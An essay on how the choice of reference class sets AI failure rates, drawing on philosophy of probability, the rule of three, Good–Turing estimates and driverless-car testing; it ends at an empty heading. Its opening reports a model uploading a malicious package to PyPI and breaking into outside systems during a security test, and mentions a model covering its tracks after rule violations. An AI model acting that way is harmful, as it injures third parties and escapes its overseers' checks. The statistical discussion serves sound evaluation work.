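# How the choice of reference class decides which AI failures count as rare

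## What a reference class is

A reference class is the set of cases in which someone counts how often an event happens in order to estimate its probability in one case. To estimate the chance that a particular fifty-year-old man will die this year, an insurer looks up what share of similar men died in earlier years. Those similar men are the reference class. But the man belongs to many groups with different death rates, and the records alone don't determine which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It also arises whenever anyone calls a failure of an AI system rare, because a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, and someone has to decide what to include in each count.

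In 2026 Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic, uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Fifteen outside systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, with a wider search for similar cases and a simulated re-enactment. Together, the two reports support at least four answers to how often such failures happen.

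| The failure, as described | Cases in the denominator | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package to PyPI | 141,006 test runs with possible internet access | 1 in 141,006 |
| A Claude model breaks into a real organisation's systems | The same 141,006 runs | 6 runs, about 1 in 23,500 |
| A Claude model breaks into a real organisation's systems | About 481 million transcripts from tests, training and agent logs | 7 runs, about 1 in 69 million |
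| Mythos 5 takes any severely harmful action | Simulated exercises with no solution inside the permitted scope | Roughly 80% |

Every row is correct. Counting any break-in, rather than only the upload, multiplies the rate by six. Measuring the break-ins against the 481 million transcripts divides that rate by nearly three thousand, though the models behaved no better. A first automated pass flagged only 9.2 million of those transcripts for signs of internet access, and a model without a connection cannot attack an outside company. The 80% figure comes from simulations, and Anthropic is unsure how well such tests predict behavior on the real internet. Still, it is the closest of these figures to an estimate of what Mythos 5 would do if someone left the connection open again.

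BTW Media, a trade publication, warned against turning the July count into a percentage because the runs differ in model, benchmark, configuration and date. This is sound advice for forecasting the next run, but every class with more than one member mixes unlike cases to some degree, so the warning does not help in choosing which rate to trust instead.

### Events, failure types and exposure

Only a class of events can have a rate, so the upload, which happened once, has no frequency of its own. It belongs to as many classes as there are true descriptions of it.

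The reference class includes all the cases, both successes and failures. A failure type is a group of failures counted together in the numerator. Deciding which failures belong to a type takes judgement. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes grouping failures that the same concrete mitigation would detect or prevent. This rule is useful, but the grouping then depends on which mitigation is chosen. Cutting the test machines off from the internet would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents, which makes them one failure type. BTW Media traced the three incidents from July to an ambiguous company name, an open software repository and an unconstrained search for targets, which no single blacklist would have stopped. On that view, they are three types with one or a few members each.

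The unit of exposure is whatever the denominator counts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. For a coin, the unit is one toss, and for a safety device, it is one occasion when someone needs it to act. For a driverless car, the unit can be a trip, a distance or a length of time. For a language model, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists a bounded task, a period of service time or a number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

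Failure counts can't be compared without a unit of exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system with more users has more chances to fail, so its failure count can rise even if its reliability stays the same. Outside researchers can collect failures from news reports, but they seldom know how many conversations took place. Evaluations can also lack a measure of exposure, and 53 of the 102 evaluations of AI agents in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gave no figure that could serve as one. Even when figures exist, a rate per tool call can't be compared with a rate per minute without converting one into the other.

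### Venn's John Smith

The English logician John Venn, whose book on probability first appeared in 1866, illustrated the problem with an imaginary man named John Smith. Suppose that Smith is fifty and that eight in ten men of that age live another eleven years. Considered only as a fifty-year-old man, Smith has an eight in ten chance of reaching sixty-one. But he may also have tuberculosis and come from a northern climate, and each attribute puts him in another class with its own death rate. Venn thought that inspecting Smith would never reveal which class was the proper one, so the choice had to come from considerations outside him.

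Venn distinguished a mild form of the problem of choosing a reference class from an aggravated one. In the mild form, the classes nest inside one another, as with animals, men, Englishmen, and Englishmen in a certain district. Members of a very wide class have too little in common with Smith to be informative about him, while a very narrow class has too few members to give a stable average. Venn advised dropping one attribute after another, enlarging the class each time, until the added members no longer make up for the lost resemblance.

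In the aggravated form of the problem, the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives. Both statistics apply to John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, but they don't settle what a doctor should tell him. Consumptive Englishmen might almost all die in Madeira or almost all recover there, and either outcome would be consistent with the two figures. Venn granted that in practice anyone would go by the state of Smith's lungs rather than his birthplace, but that preference rests on medical knowledge that the statistics do not contain.

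Venn also pointed out that it matters who chooses the class. An insurance office could cover Smith at the English rate or the consumptive rate and break even on both, as long as consumptive Englishmen kept applying under each heading in the same proportions. Once they noticed that consumptives paid less, they would all apply as consumptives, and both tables would become inaccurate. A company that chooses how to classify its own failures is in much the same position as those applicants.

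### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

In 1949 Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who understood probability as long-run frequency, gave the advice that most later writers have started from: use the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, writes out the reasoning behind it. The frequency of an outcome $T$ in a class $R$ is the share of $R$'s members that have the outcome:

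$$\text{freq}(T \mid R) = \frac{|T \cap R|}{|R|}$$

If this share is $r$ and John Smith belongs to $R$, there is a reason to give Smith's case the probability $r$. A conflicting figure from a more specific class overrides that reason. When two classes overlap but neither contains the other, neither figure overrides the other, and Reichenbach held that no formal rule could decide between them. One has to collect data on the overlap, which for Smith means data on consumptive Englishmen.

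Thorn disagrees and proposes a rule. Pair every member of the first class with every member of the second, keep only the pairs in which both members have the outcome or both lack it, and see what share of the remaining pairs have it. If the two original frequencies are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the share is

$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)}$$

Smith paired with himself is always one of the remaining pairs, and the class of pairs is more specific than either class he started in, so the usual preference for specific classes favors using it. In the Madeira example, the frequencies of harm are 0.9 and 0.1 if we count everyone who doesn't benefit from Madeira as harmed. The rule then gives 0.5, which is reasonable when we don't know whether Smith will be harmed.

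The rule looks much less attractive when the outcome is rare. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 coding requests and on one in 1,000 requests written in German. The formula gives a failure rate of about one in a million for coding requests in German. But the model might fail on one in 1,000 requests whatever the language or task, in which case the estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000. Reichenbach's advice to look at the overlap seems safer, at least for rare failures.

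In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek set out weaknesses in Reichenbach's main advice. The word "reliable" is vague. It might refer to the number of cases, how recent they are or whether they make a fair sample, and Reichenbach set no standard for any of these. Anthropic's sample is large, at 141,006 runs, but it contains only six break-ins, and two more would have raised the rate by a third. Two classes may also be equally narrow, as when each adds a different detail to the same starting class. Many other classes can't be ranked by narrowness at all. Some of Mythos 5's runs took place in exercises from Irregular, the outside firm that built the misconfigured tests, and some did not; other models also ran Irregular's exercises. Neither "runs by Mythos 5" nor "runs in Irregular's exercises" contains the other, so the instruction to take the narrower one can't be followed. Classes could be ranked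 by number of members instead, but a smaller class need not resemble the case any better.

Each added detail narrows the class, and enough details leave a class with one member: this model, in this run, on this day. The frequency in such a class is either 1/1 or 0/1, but nobody knows which before the event, and afterwards the number only repeats what happened. Thorn observes that if so narrow a class could override wider ones, it would override every informative statistic. In Reichenbach's advice, only the demand for reliable statistics stops the class from narrowing to a single event, and Hájek finds that demand vague.

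### Why other accounts of probability do not escape

Hájek argued that the reference class problem also affects rival definitions of probability, although many philosophers have treated it as a fatal objection only to defining probability as frequency.

The classical account, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, takes probability to be the share of equally possible cases in which the event occurs. That share depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In an example that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made well known, a factory produces cubes with edges of up to two centimetres. The chance that the next cube has an edge of one centimetre or less is a half if all edge lengths are equally possible, a quarter if all face areas are, and an eighth if all volumes are.

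On the logical account, which Rudolf Carnap developed, probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. The evidence takes the place of the reference class: "Smith is English" and "Smith is consumptive" give different degrees of support to the hypothesis that he will survive. Those degrees also depend on the formal language used. The propensity account treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so one has to specify the set-up. The PyPI run was an instance of both a Claude model in a capture-the-flag exercise and Mythos 5 in an exercise with an open connection and no legitimate solution. These two set-ups have different tendencies to produce an attack on outsiders.

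The remaining account, subjectivism, identifies probabilities with a person's degrees of belief, or credences. If it requires a person to match credences to known frequencies, it has to specify which frequencies, and the reference class problem returns. The problem does not arise if the theory requires only that credences be consistent with one another, but Hájek objects that this version, like similar versions of the other accounts, is a "no-theory" theory that leaves it unclear why anyone should let probability guide their actions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) draws on Hájek to argue similarly that replacing propensities with credences does not help, because the hard question is which objective considerations ought to constrain the credences.

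A strict subjectivist such as Bruno de Finetti could answer that deciding which cases are alike is a personal judgement that no theory should make for anyone. This position is consistent, but it doesn't much help a developer and a regulator who disagree about whether a failure is rare, since both of their views may be coherent.

Hájek then divided the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of an event really is, given that it seems to have several. He thinks this problem dissolves. Textbooks usually start with the probability of $A$ by itself and define the probability of $A$ given $B$ as $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$. Hájek instead takes the probability of $A$ given $B$ as basic. Smith's chance of surviving given that he is English and his chance given that he is consumptive are then different quantities, and they conflict no more than a passenger's speeds relative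 to the train and to the ground.

The epistemological problem is which of those quantities a person should act on, and Hájek concedes that it remains. The doctor still has to decide whether to send Smith to Madeira. Statistical methods can make this problem easier for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, but *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* accepts that they cannot solve it for one individual.

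### What a claim of rarity must state

If every probability is conditional on something, then "this failure is rare" is an incomplete statement. The speaker also has to specify the type of failure, the unit of exposure, the conditions under which the cases arose, and the frequency below which a failure counts as rare.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, comes close to fully specifying a failure rate. It reports that in internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, and it lists these under the heading of covering its tracks after rule violations. This gives the failure type, the test conditions, the unit and an upper limit on the rate. A reader can still object that ordinary users may put the model in other situations, or that one in 100,000 is not rare enough. At ten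 million interactions a day, that limit would allow up to a hundred such episodes.

The failure type needs particular care, because a failure and the harm that follows from it are separate events. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, fixes the kind of failure, the unit of exposure, the time horizon and the kind of harm before it allows any probability, and then splits the expected loss per unit of exposure into factors:

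$$P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times \text{average severity of the harm}$$

Harm can be rare because the model seldom fails or because safeguards catch most of its failures. A reader told only that "incidents are rare" can't tell which is true, and the difference matters when someone runs the model without the safeguards, as Anthropic did in its security tests.

The unit matters just as much when comparing two claims of rarity. For the later model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said one group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is a single output from the model. That ceiling is ten times the one for Mythos Preview, which was a share of interactions. But one interaction can contain many completions, and the two figures cover different kinds of misbehaviour, so they do not show which model misbehaved more often.

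## How splitting and merging classes changes a failure rate

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent 1,000,000 times and records 100 failures. The developer will release the agent only if no type of failure occurs in more than 1 in 100,000 runs. If all the failures count as one type, the rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. If an engineer instead sorts the failures by what went wrong and gets 50 types with two failures each, each type has a rate of 1 in 500,000, so all of them pass.

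A second engineer sorts the runs instead and finds that 80 of the 100 failures happened in 4,000 runs that shared a feature, such as the agent's password expiring partway through. The failure rate among those runs is 2%.

Both engineers could say they had moved to narrower classes, but the first split the failures in the numerator into groups and kept the denominator at 1,000,000, which can only make failures look rarer. The second limited the denominator to runs that met a condition, which can make failures look rarer or more common.

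### Adding rates and averaging them

When failure types share a denominator and no failure belongs to two types, their rates add up to the overall rate. Fifty types that each have a rate of 1/500,000, for example, add up to 1/10,000. No type can have a higher rate than the whole, so a developer can often keep splitting until every type passes. More testing won't reveal the problem, because each type's rate will stay roughly the same. Allowing for chance won't reveal it either. Two failures in a million runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 6.3 per million, which is still below the limit of 10 per million.

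The developer has to split the limit along with the failures. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the whole agent is divided equally among the fifty types, each type gets a limit of 1 in 5 million. Setting a separate limit for each type can make sense when some types do far more harm than others, but then someone has to settle the list of types at the same time as the limits.

Rates for separate groups of runs don't add up in this way. They average, with each group weighted by its share of the runs:

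$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i P(\text{class}_i)\,P(\text{failure} \mid \text{class}_i)$$

In the example, 0.4% of the runs fail at a rate of 2% and the other 99.6% fail at a rate of 1 in 49,800, for an overall rate of 1 in 10,000. Because the overall rate is a weighted average of the class rates, no way of dividing up the runs can make every class have a lower failure rate than the whole. A developer who wants to make the agent look more reliable by dividing up the runs has to leave a class out, perhaps by quoting 1 in 49,800 as the rate "in normal operation".

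The 2% is also easy to confuse with a third figure, the chance that a run both meets the condition and fails. That chance is 80 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 12,500, and it is useful for predicting how many such failures will occur if the agent's work stays the same. For someone whose password has just expired, the 2% is the relevant figure. Car-safety engineers keep the two apart by grading how often a situation occurs (its exposure class) separately from what could go wrong in it.

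An agent's overall failure rate can change even when the agent does not, because the share of runs in each class can change. If passwords expired in half of all runs, the overall rate would be about 1 in 100. If they expired in only 400 runs per million, it would be about 1 in 36,000, and the agent would seem to have improved. Similarly, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that driverless-car tests sorted into classes can support an estimate of overall reliability only if the tester uses information about how often each class, and each case within it, arises in operation.

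### What a clean test record proves

If a class contains no failures at all, its observed rate is zero, but its true rate may not be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an upper bound for small medical trials in which nobody suffers the side effect of interest. If each of $n$ independent runs fails with probability $p$, the chance that all of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The higher the failure rate, the more surprising a clean record would be. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of a clean record has fallen to 5%:

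$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. A small sample gives only a loose upper bound on the failure rate. In Carter and Woolson's example, if a treatment is given to seven patients and none loses hearing, we can conclude with 90% confidence only that it damages the hearing of fewer than 31% of patients.

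If an agent completes 30,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the developer divides those tests equally among 30 classes, such as kinds of task, each class has 1,000 tests, and its bound is 3 in 1,000, thirty times weaker. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 for every class, the developer needs 30,000 tests without a failure in each, or 900,000 in all.

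Even then, each of the thirty bounds has a 5% risk of error. For 95% confidence that all thirty hold at once, the developer can allow each bound a thirtieth of that risk, which raises the 3 in the formula to 6.4 and the total to about 1.9 million tests. Few developers could run this many tests for a fine partition, unless they had grounds for treating some classes as alike and combining their evidence.

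The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, describes how regulatory guidance uses the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that emerge only after a drug goes on sale, and warns that this can make them look more frequent than they are. A side effect that never appeared in a trial of 300 people gets an upper limit of 1 in 100 on its frequency, however rare it may be. Likewise, a bound of 3 in 1,000 for a class of tasks reflects how few tests the class received and gives no reason to think that the agent is worse at those tasks.

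### Fixing surprises one at a time

Testing usually turns up failures, and developers fix them. How much this helps depends on how the failures are spread across types. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk on autonomous-vehicle safety, Koopman (2018) considered a hypothetical developer whose car had met an unsafe surprise every million miles over a billion miles of test driving.

In Koopman's first example, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. The billion-mile test encounters each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. In the second example, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once per 100 billion miles. The test reveals only about 1,000 of them. Fixing those leaves 99,000, and the average distance between surprises grows from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Halving the original rate would take about 69 billion miles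 of driving, even if every fix worked the first time.

The second example has a heavy tail, meaning that very many event types, each rare on its own, together make up a substantial share of the total. The arithmetic is the same as for the agent's 50 failure types. If 10,000 types of driving scenario (a traffic situation and how it unfolds) each arise once per billion miles, a tester might reasonably ignore any one of them on its own. Together they arise once every 100,000 miles.

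Collecting more road data shrinks such a tail slowly. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) imagine a test programme with 100 million miles of recorded driving. About 950 of the 10,000 scenario types would appear in that data, and one of the remaining 9,050 or so would still arise once every 110,000 miles. They conclude that it may be too expensive for a developer to discover enough of the unknown hazards before deployment, even when all the evidence on known hazards is favourable.

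The argument is limited because a car can encounter a rare scenario without failing. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), a survey of perception failures, notes that a rare case need not be difficult, even if it never came up during development. If a car mishandled one in a hundred of its encounters with the 10,000 scenario types, it would fail once every 10 million miles.

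Second, a long list of rare faults need not account for much of the risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. In a program with sixty such bugs and one five-year bug, the five-year bug would cause about seventeen times as many failures as the other sixty combined. Rare types of fault account for much of the risk only if there are enough of them to make up for their rarity, and a count of the types is not enough to show that.

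Third, the number of types depends on how much each repair covers. If Koopman's 100,000 surprises fell into 100 groups of 1,000, and one repair could fix a whole group, the second example would become the first. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a summary of the argument, Koopman grants that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but suspects that it won't be enough. Repairs can also cover less than their designers intend. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt in 2026 to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Developers can find out how much a repair covers only by testing it on new cases.

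### Estimating the failure types not yet seen

Koopman's two examples have the same overall rate of surprises, but a tester can tell which situation the car is in by checking how often each type of surprise repeats. In the first example, the 1,000 surprises consist of 100 types that each occurred about ten times, whereas in the second, nearly every surprise is of a type that occurred only once.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate from this kind of clue while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If a sample of $n$ observations contains $f_1$ types that occur exactly once, then

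$$P(\text{next observation is of an unseen type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If any one of the $n$ observations had come last, it would have been new only if its type occurs nowhere else in the sample. This is true of $f_1$ of them, and the next observation should behave much like the others, so its chance of being new is about $f_1/n$. In Koopman's second example, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of types seen once, so roughly 99% of future surprises should be of new types. Fixing the known types therefore removes only about 1% of future surprises, which agrees with Koopman's figure of 1.01 million miles.

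Applied to the agent's million runs, the same formula gives different answers depending on how the engineer sorts the 100 failures.

| How the engineer sorts the failures | Failure types seen once | Estimated chance that the next run shows a new type |
|---|---|---|
| One type | 0 | 0 |
| 50 types with two failures each | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but with 20 of the types split in two | 40 | 1 in 25,000 |
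| 100 types with one failure each | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

The agent and its logs are the same in every row. In the last row, the estimated chance of a new type of failure equals the chance of any failure, so the developer should expect every future failure to be of a new type. Splitting makes each type look rarer, but beyond a certain point it also makes the list of types look less complete. A regulator who asked for both the rate of each type and the estimated chance of a new type would make it harder to pass by splitting, though splitting the failures into 50 pairs would still work.

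The same effect appears in real data. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* sorted failures from about 5,000 real coding sessions into 538 types. At most 1,033 sessions failed, an average of fewer than two per type. In simulated testing on these data, the chance that the next session would show a new type fell slowly, from about 15% to below 10%. A coarser sorting would have brought it down faster. The researchers also simulated the opposite extreme, in which 5% of sessions fail and every failure counts as a new type. The chance of a new type then stays at 5% however long testing continues.

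Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured a related quantity, the share of cases that fall in classes with too few examples. They sorted recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, then into 78 combinations that also included intensity of movement. This share rose at each step, although the recordings were the same. When they sorted another set of recordings even more finely, about 95% of cases fell in classes with fewer than five examples. They got 95% again for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Pal and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning in use, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because sorting more finely can push the figure towards 100%.

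Sorting failures by superficial differences has the same effect as deliberately splitting a class. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which tracks new language-model outputs, grouped its samples by form rather than meaning, so paraphrases ended up in separate groups. This inflated the number of types seen once, so the paper presents its estimates as upper bounds. An automated tool that sorts failure reports by their wording would similarly overstate how many kinds of failure are new.

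Overstating novelty can be the safer error. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software generated inputs to find vulnerabilities. It treats each distinct behavior of the software as a species and uses the chance of discovering a new species as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an undiscovered vulnerability. New behaviors are usually harmless, so the bound may be much too high, but it is useful even when testing has found no vulnerabilities. It applies only to inputs like those the fuzzer generates, which may differ greatly from what users type.

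The possible error in the Good–Turing estimate is also a problem for rare failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a general bound on this error. For a million independent observations at 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.5 percentage points. That is fifty times the agent's entire failure rate, so the bound doesn't help in the running example.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* uses a bound that is tighter because it adapts to the data. The method works like a gambler betting on each session that the chance of a new failure type has dropped below a chosen level, and a large enough fortune counts as proof. The developer can check the bound after every session and stop when it is low enough. On the coding data, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. Showing that it was below 1 in 100,000 would take far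 more, since even the rule of three requires 300,000 clean runs.

### Classes drawn after the event

The rule of three is valid only if the tester decides what to count before seeing the results. Suppose 30,000 runs produce one failure, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6 in 10,000. If an engineer then finds something unusual about that failure and declares it a separate type, the remaining type has no failures and its bound drops to 1 in 10,000. Doing this for each of the 100 failures in the million runs would leave zero "other failures" and a bound of 3 per million, even though the same runs produced 100 failures.

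A developer can legitimately repair the cause of a failure and start a new count with fresh tests of the repaired system. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* also allows a tester to define types of failure during testing, provided that the rule for recognising a new type is set beforehand. Under that rule, a familiar failure must never become new again because more failures have been recorded, and an exact repeat must never count as new. Grouping failures by the mitigation they share can satisfy both conditions.

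People can also draw the class too narrowly by searching for the conditions under which a system looks worst. Suppose the 100 failures had been scattered at random over the million runs, and a critic divided the runs into 250 groups of 4,000. The average group would contain 0.4 failures, but about two of the groups would contain three or more by luck alone. The critic could then report that under certain conditions the system fails at least seven times as often as average. Eighty failures in one group, as in the expired-password example, are far too many to be luck. But the more groups someone has searched, the stronger a pattern has to be to rule out luck. Running new tests under the same condition would check whether the pattern is real.

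In public disputes, people usually choose the reference class after the incident. Koopman complains that driverless-car companies use "edge case" to deflect attention from embarrassing news stories. A child near a road is among the most ordinary things a car encounters, but an incident can sound like a one-off when the child is described as wearing a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights. If a company had not listed children in raincoats as a separate class before the incident, it has no principled reason to use that class as the denominator afterward.

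Koopman's remedy is to define an edge case as anything under-represented in the car's training data, whether or not it is rare in the world. On this definition, any mistake that doesn't come from an equipment defect is an edge case. This suits Koopman's purpose, but it means that calling a failure an edge case gives no information about how often it will recur.

### Failures with a shared cause

The sums and averages at the start of this section hold even when one failure makes another more likely, but the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume independent observations. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons why software failures cluster. The inputs that trigger a fault may arrive one after another, as when the weather suddenly changes around a driverless car. A first failure may corrupt the program's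 internal state and cause others. The surroundings may also become steadily more demanding, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

A clean record can be much weaker evidence when the tests are not independent. Suppose the 30,000 clean tests came in 300 batches of 100, and each batch shared a server configuration that decided whether its tests passed. There would be only 300 independent observations, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes seriously optimistic, depending on the assessor's prior beliefs and how any failures were arranged. In some of their models, a system with no failures warrants less confidence than one with a few. One plausible reason is that a few isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while an unbroken run of successes might mean that all the tests were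 run under easy conditions.

Clustering also hides how likely new types of failure are. Suppose that the agent's million runs were 500,000 tasks, each attempted twice, and that whenever a task failed, it failed the same way both times. This would explain why each of the 50 failure types occurred exactly twice. No type occurs only once when failures are counted by run, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. When they are counted by task, all 50 types occur once, and the estimate is 50 in 500,000, or 1 in 10,000 tasks. Tasks fail at the same rate, so every future failure should be of a new type, a problem that both of the regulator's checks missed.

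Real text shows a milder version of the effect. *Forking* (2026), a study of language-model training, used Good–Turing to predict how often a word sequence would continue in a way not found in the training text. For two-word contexts, the predictions were 87–88% of the true figure. *Forking* notes that natural text departs from the independence the formula assumes.

A shared cause can matter even when the average failure rate is correct. If each of 1,000 robotaxis needed help from a remote human operator once in 1,000 hours of driving, the fleet would average one call an hour, which a single operator could probably handle. But if a power outage darkened every traffic light in a city, most of the fleet might call within minutes. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges. A failure rate per car or per mile isn't enough to tell whether a company needs to, so the company also has to count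 outages.

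## Statistical methods for choosing a class

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but this rule doesn't specify how much reliability to give up for a closer match. Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between variance and bias. Variance is how much an estimate would change by chance from one sample to another, and bias is how far it would be from the truth on average. An estimate from a narrow class has high variance, while one from a broad class may be biased for any one case.

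Suppose a developer has logs of 10,000 runs of an agent and wants to know how often it fails at database migrations. Unknown to the developer, the true failure rate is 4% for migrations and 2% for all runs together. The typical error of an estimate combines the two problems:

$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

| Class used for the estimate | Bias (percentage points) | Spread due to chance | Typical error |
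|---|---|---|---|
| 50 migrations | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| All 10,000 runs | −2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 200 migrations | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the logs contain only 50 migrations, the broad class gives the smaller typical error, even though its rate is half the true rate. The narrow class becomes the better choice at about 96 migrations.

This measure treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, which is questionable for safety. The broad class would almost always make migrations look safer than they are. Estimates from 50 migrations would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, although about one such sample in eight would contain no failures. The developer also can't fill in the table, because the bias depends on the true rate for migrations, which is unknown. The methods below try to address this problem.

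### Classes that no further split would change

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that a reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it would change the probability of the outcome. If the agent fails in 4% of migrations whatever their size, language or time of day, all migrations can go in one class. A larger class then reduces variance without adding bias, so the class should be as large as possible. As Thorn notes in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Salmon recommended the broadest homogeneous class where Reichenbach recommended the narrowest reliable one, but the two rules often agree, since under both the developer should use a subclass if its rate is known to differ.

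The words "no further division" cause a difficulty, because anyone can divide a class into its failures and its successes, which changes the rate to 100% in one part and 0% in the other. Thorn gives the example of predicting whether a dachshund named Flint will live to twelve. Flint belongs to a class that also contains all the dachshunds that died before that age. This class is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but it is useless for predicting Flint's lifespan. Thorn points out that someone could construct a class like this for any case.

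There are too many ways to divide a class to check them all, even counting only divisions that someone could make before knowing the outcome. Thirty yes-or-no facts about each run give over a billion combinations. Aaron Roth and Alexander Williams Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, conclude that nobody can find a homogeneous class, or even verify one, with finite data and computation. When failures are rare, testing even one division takes a lot of data. If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs overall, but three times as often in one half of its runs as in the other, a tester needs roughly 300,000 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tests can therefore give good evidence that a class is mixed but cannot establish that it is homogeneous.

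### Model selection

Cheng (2009) proposed a more modest approach for courts in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*. In one example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants to compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant points out that she smokes. Both classes are plausible, so a jury's intuition is little help in choosing between them.

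Cheng argues that this is the same problem as choosing how complicated a curve to draw through a set of points. A very complicated curve follows the random noise in the data and predicts new points badly, as does a rate from a very narrow class. A curve that is too simple misses the real pattern, as does a rate from a very broad class. Statisticians have formulas for striking the balance, and the best known is the Akaike information criterion:

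$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of rates estimated from the data, $L$ is the probability of the data under the fitted model, and a lower score is better. Putting migrations in their own class adds one rate, which adds 2 points to the score, so the split is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than 2 points. Suppose the 10,000 runs include 200 failures, and the observed failure rate for migrations is 4%. If there are 50 migrations with 2 failures, the split improves the fit by only 0.8 points, so a single class scores better. If there are 200 migrations with 8 failures, the larger sample gives stronger evidence that migrations have a different rate, and the split scores better because it improves the fit by 3.3 points.

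So a developer who uses this criterion will leave a small class merged with the rest until the data show that it differs. This is reasonable for predicting most runs, but merging migrations with everything else is not evidence that they are equally safe.

Cheng concedes that nobody knows how to find the single best model and claims only that the criteria can compare the classes the two parties propose. That is enough for a court, which has to decide only between those parties. A regulator could use the same procedure if it proposed classes of its own. But if the developer is the only party proposing classes, the criteria will only identify the best class on a list that may contain no good ones.

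The mathematician James Franklin replied that Akaike's formula is a respectable option but not the only one. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, prefers to identify the features of a case that are correlated with the outcome and use the class of cases that share all of them. Both writers discuss Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler whose sentence depended on how much he had carried through New York's Kennedy Airport on seven earlier trips. The court estimated that amount from what was found on other Nigerian smugglers caught there. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but there was no reason to think that job was relevant to how much heroin he carried.

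Franklin's rule gives a definite answer when the class with all the relevant features is large enough. When that class is too small or empty, the wider classes may give conflicting answers, and Franklin calls the problem of combining them unsolved. Franklin also notes that two features can matter together even if neither matters alone. If an agent fails only when a password has expired and a backup is running, its failures could show almost no correlation with either condition, so a tester who checked features one at a time might miss the combination.

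### Partial pooling

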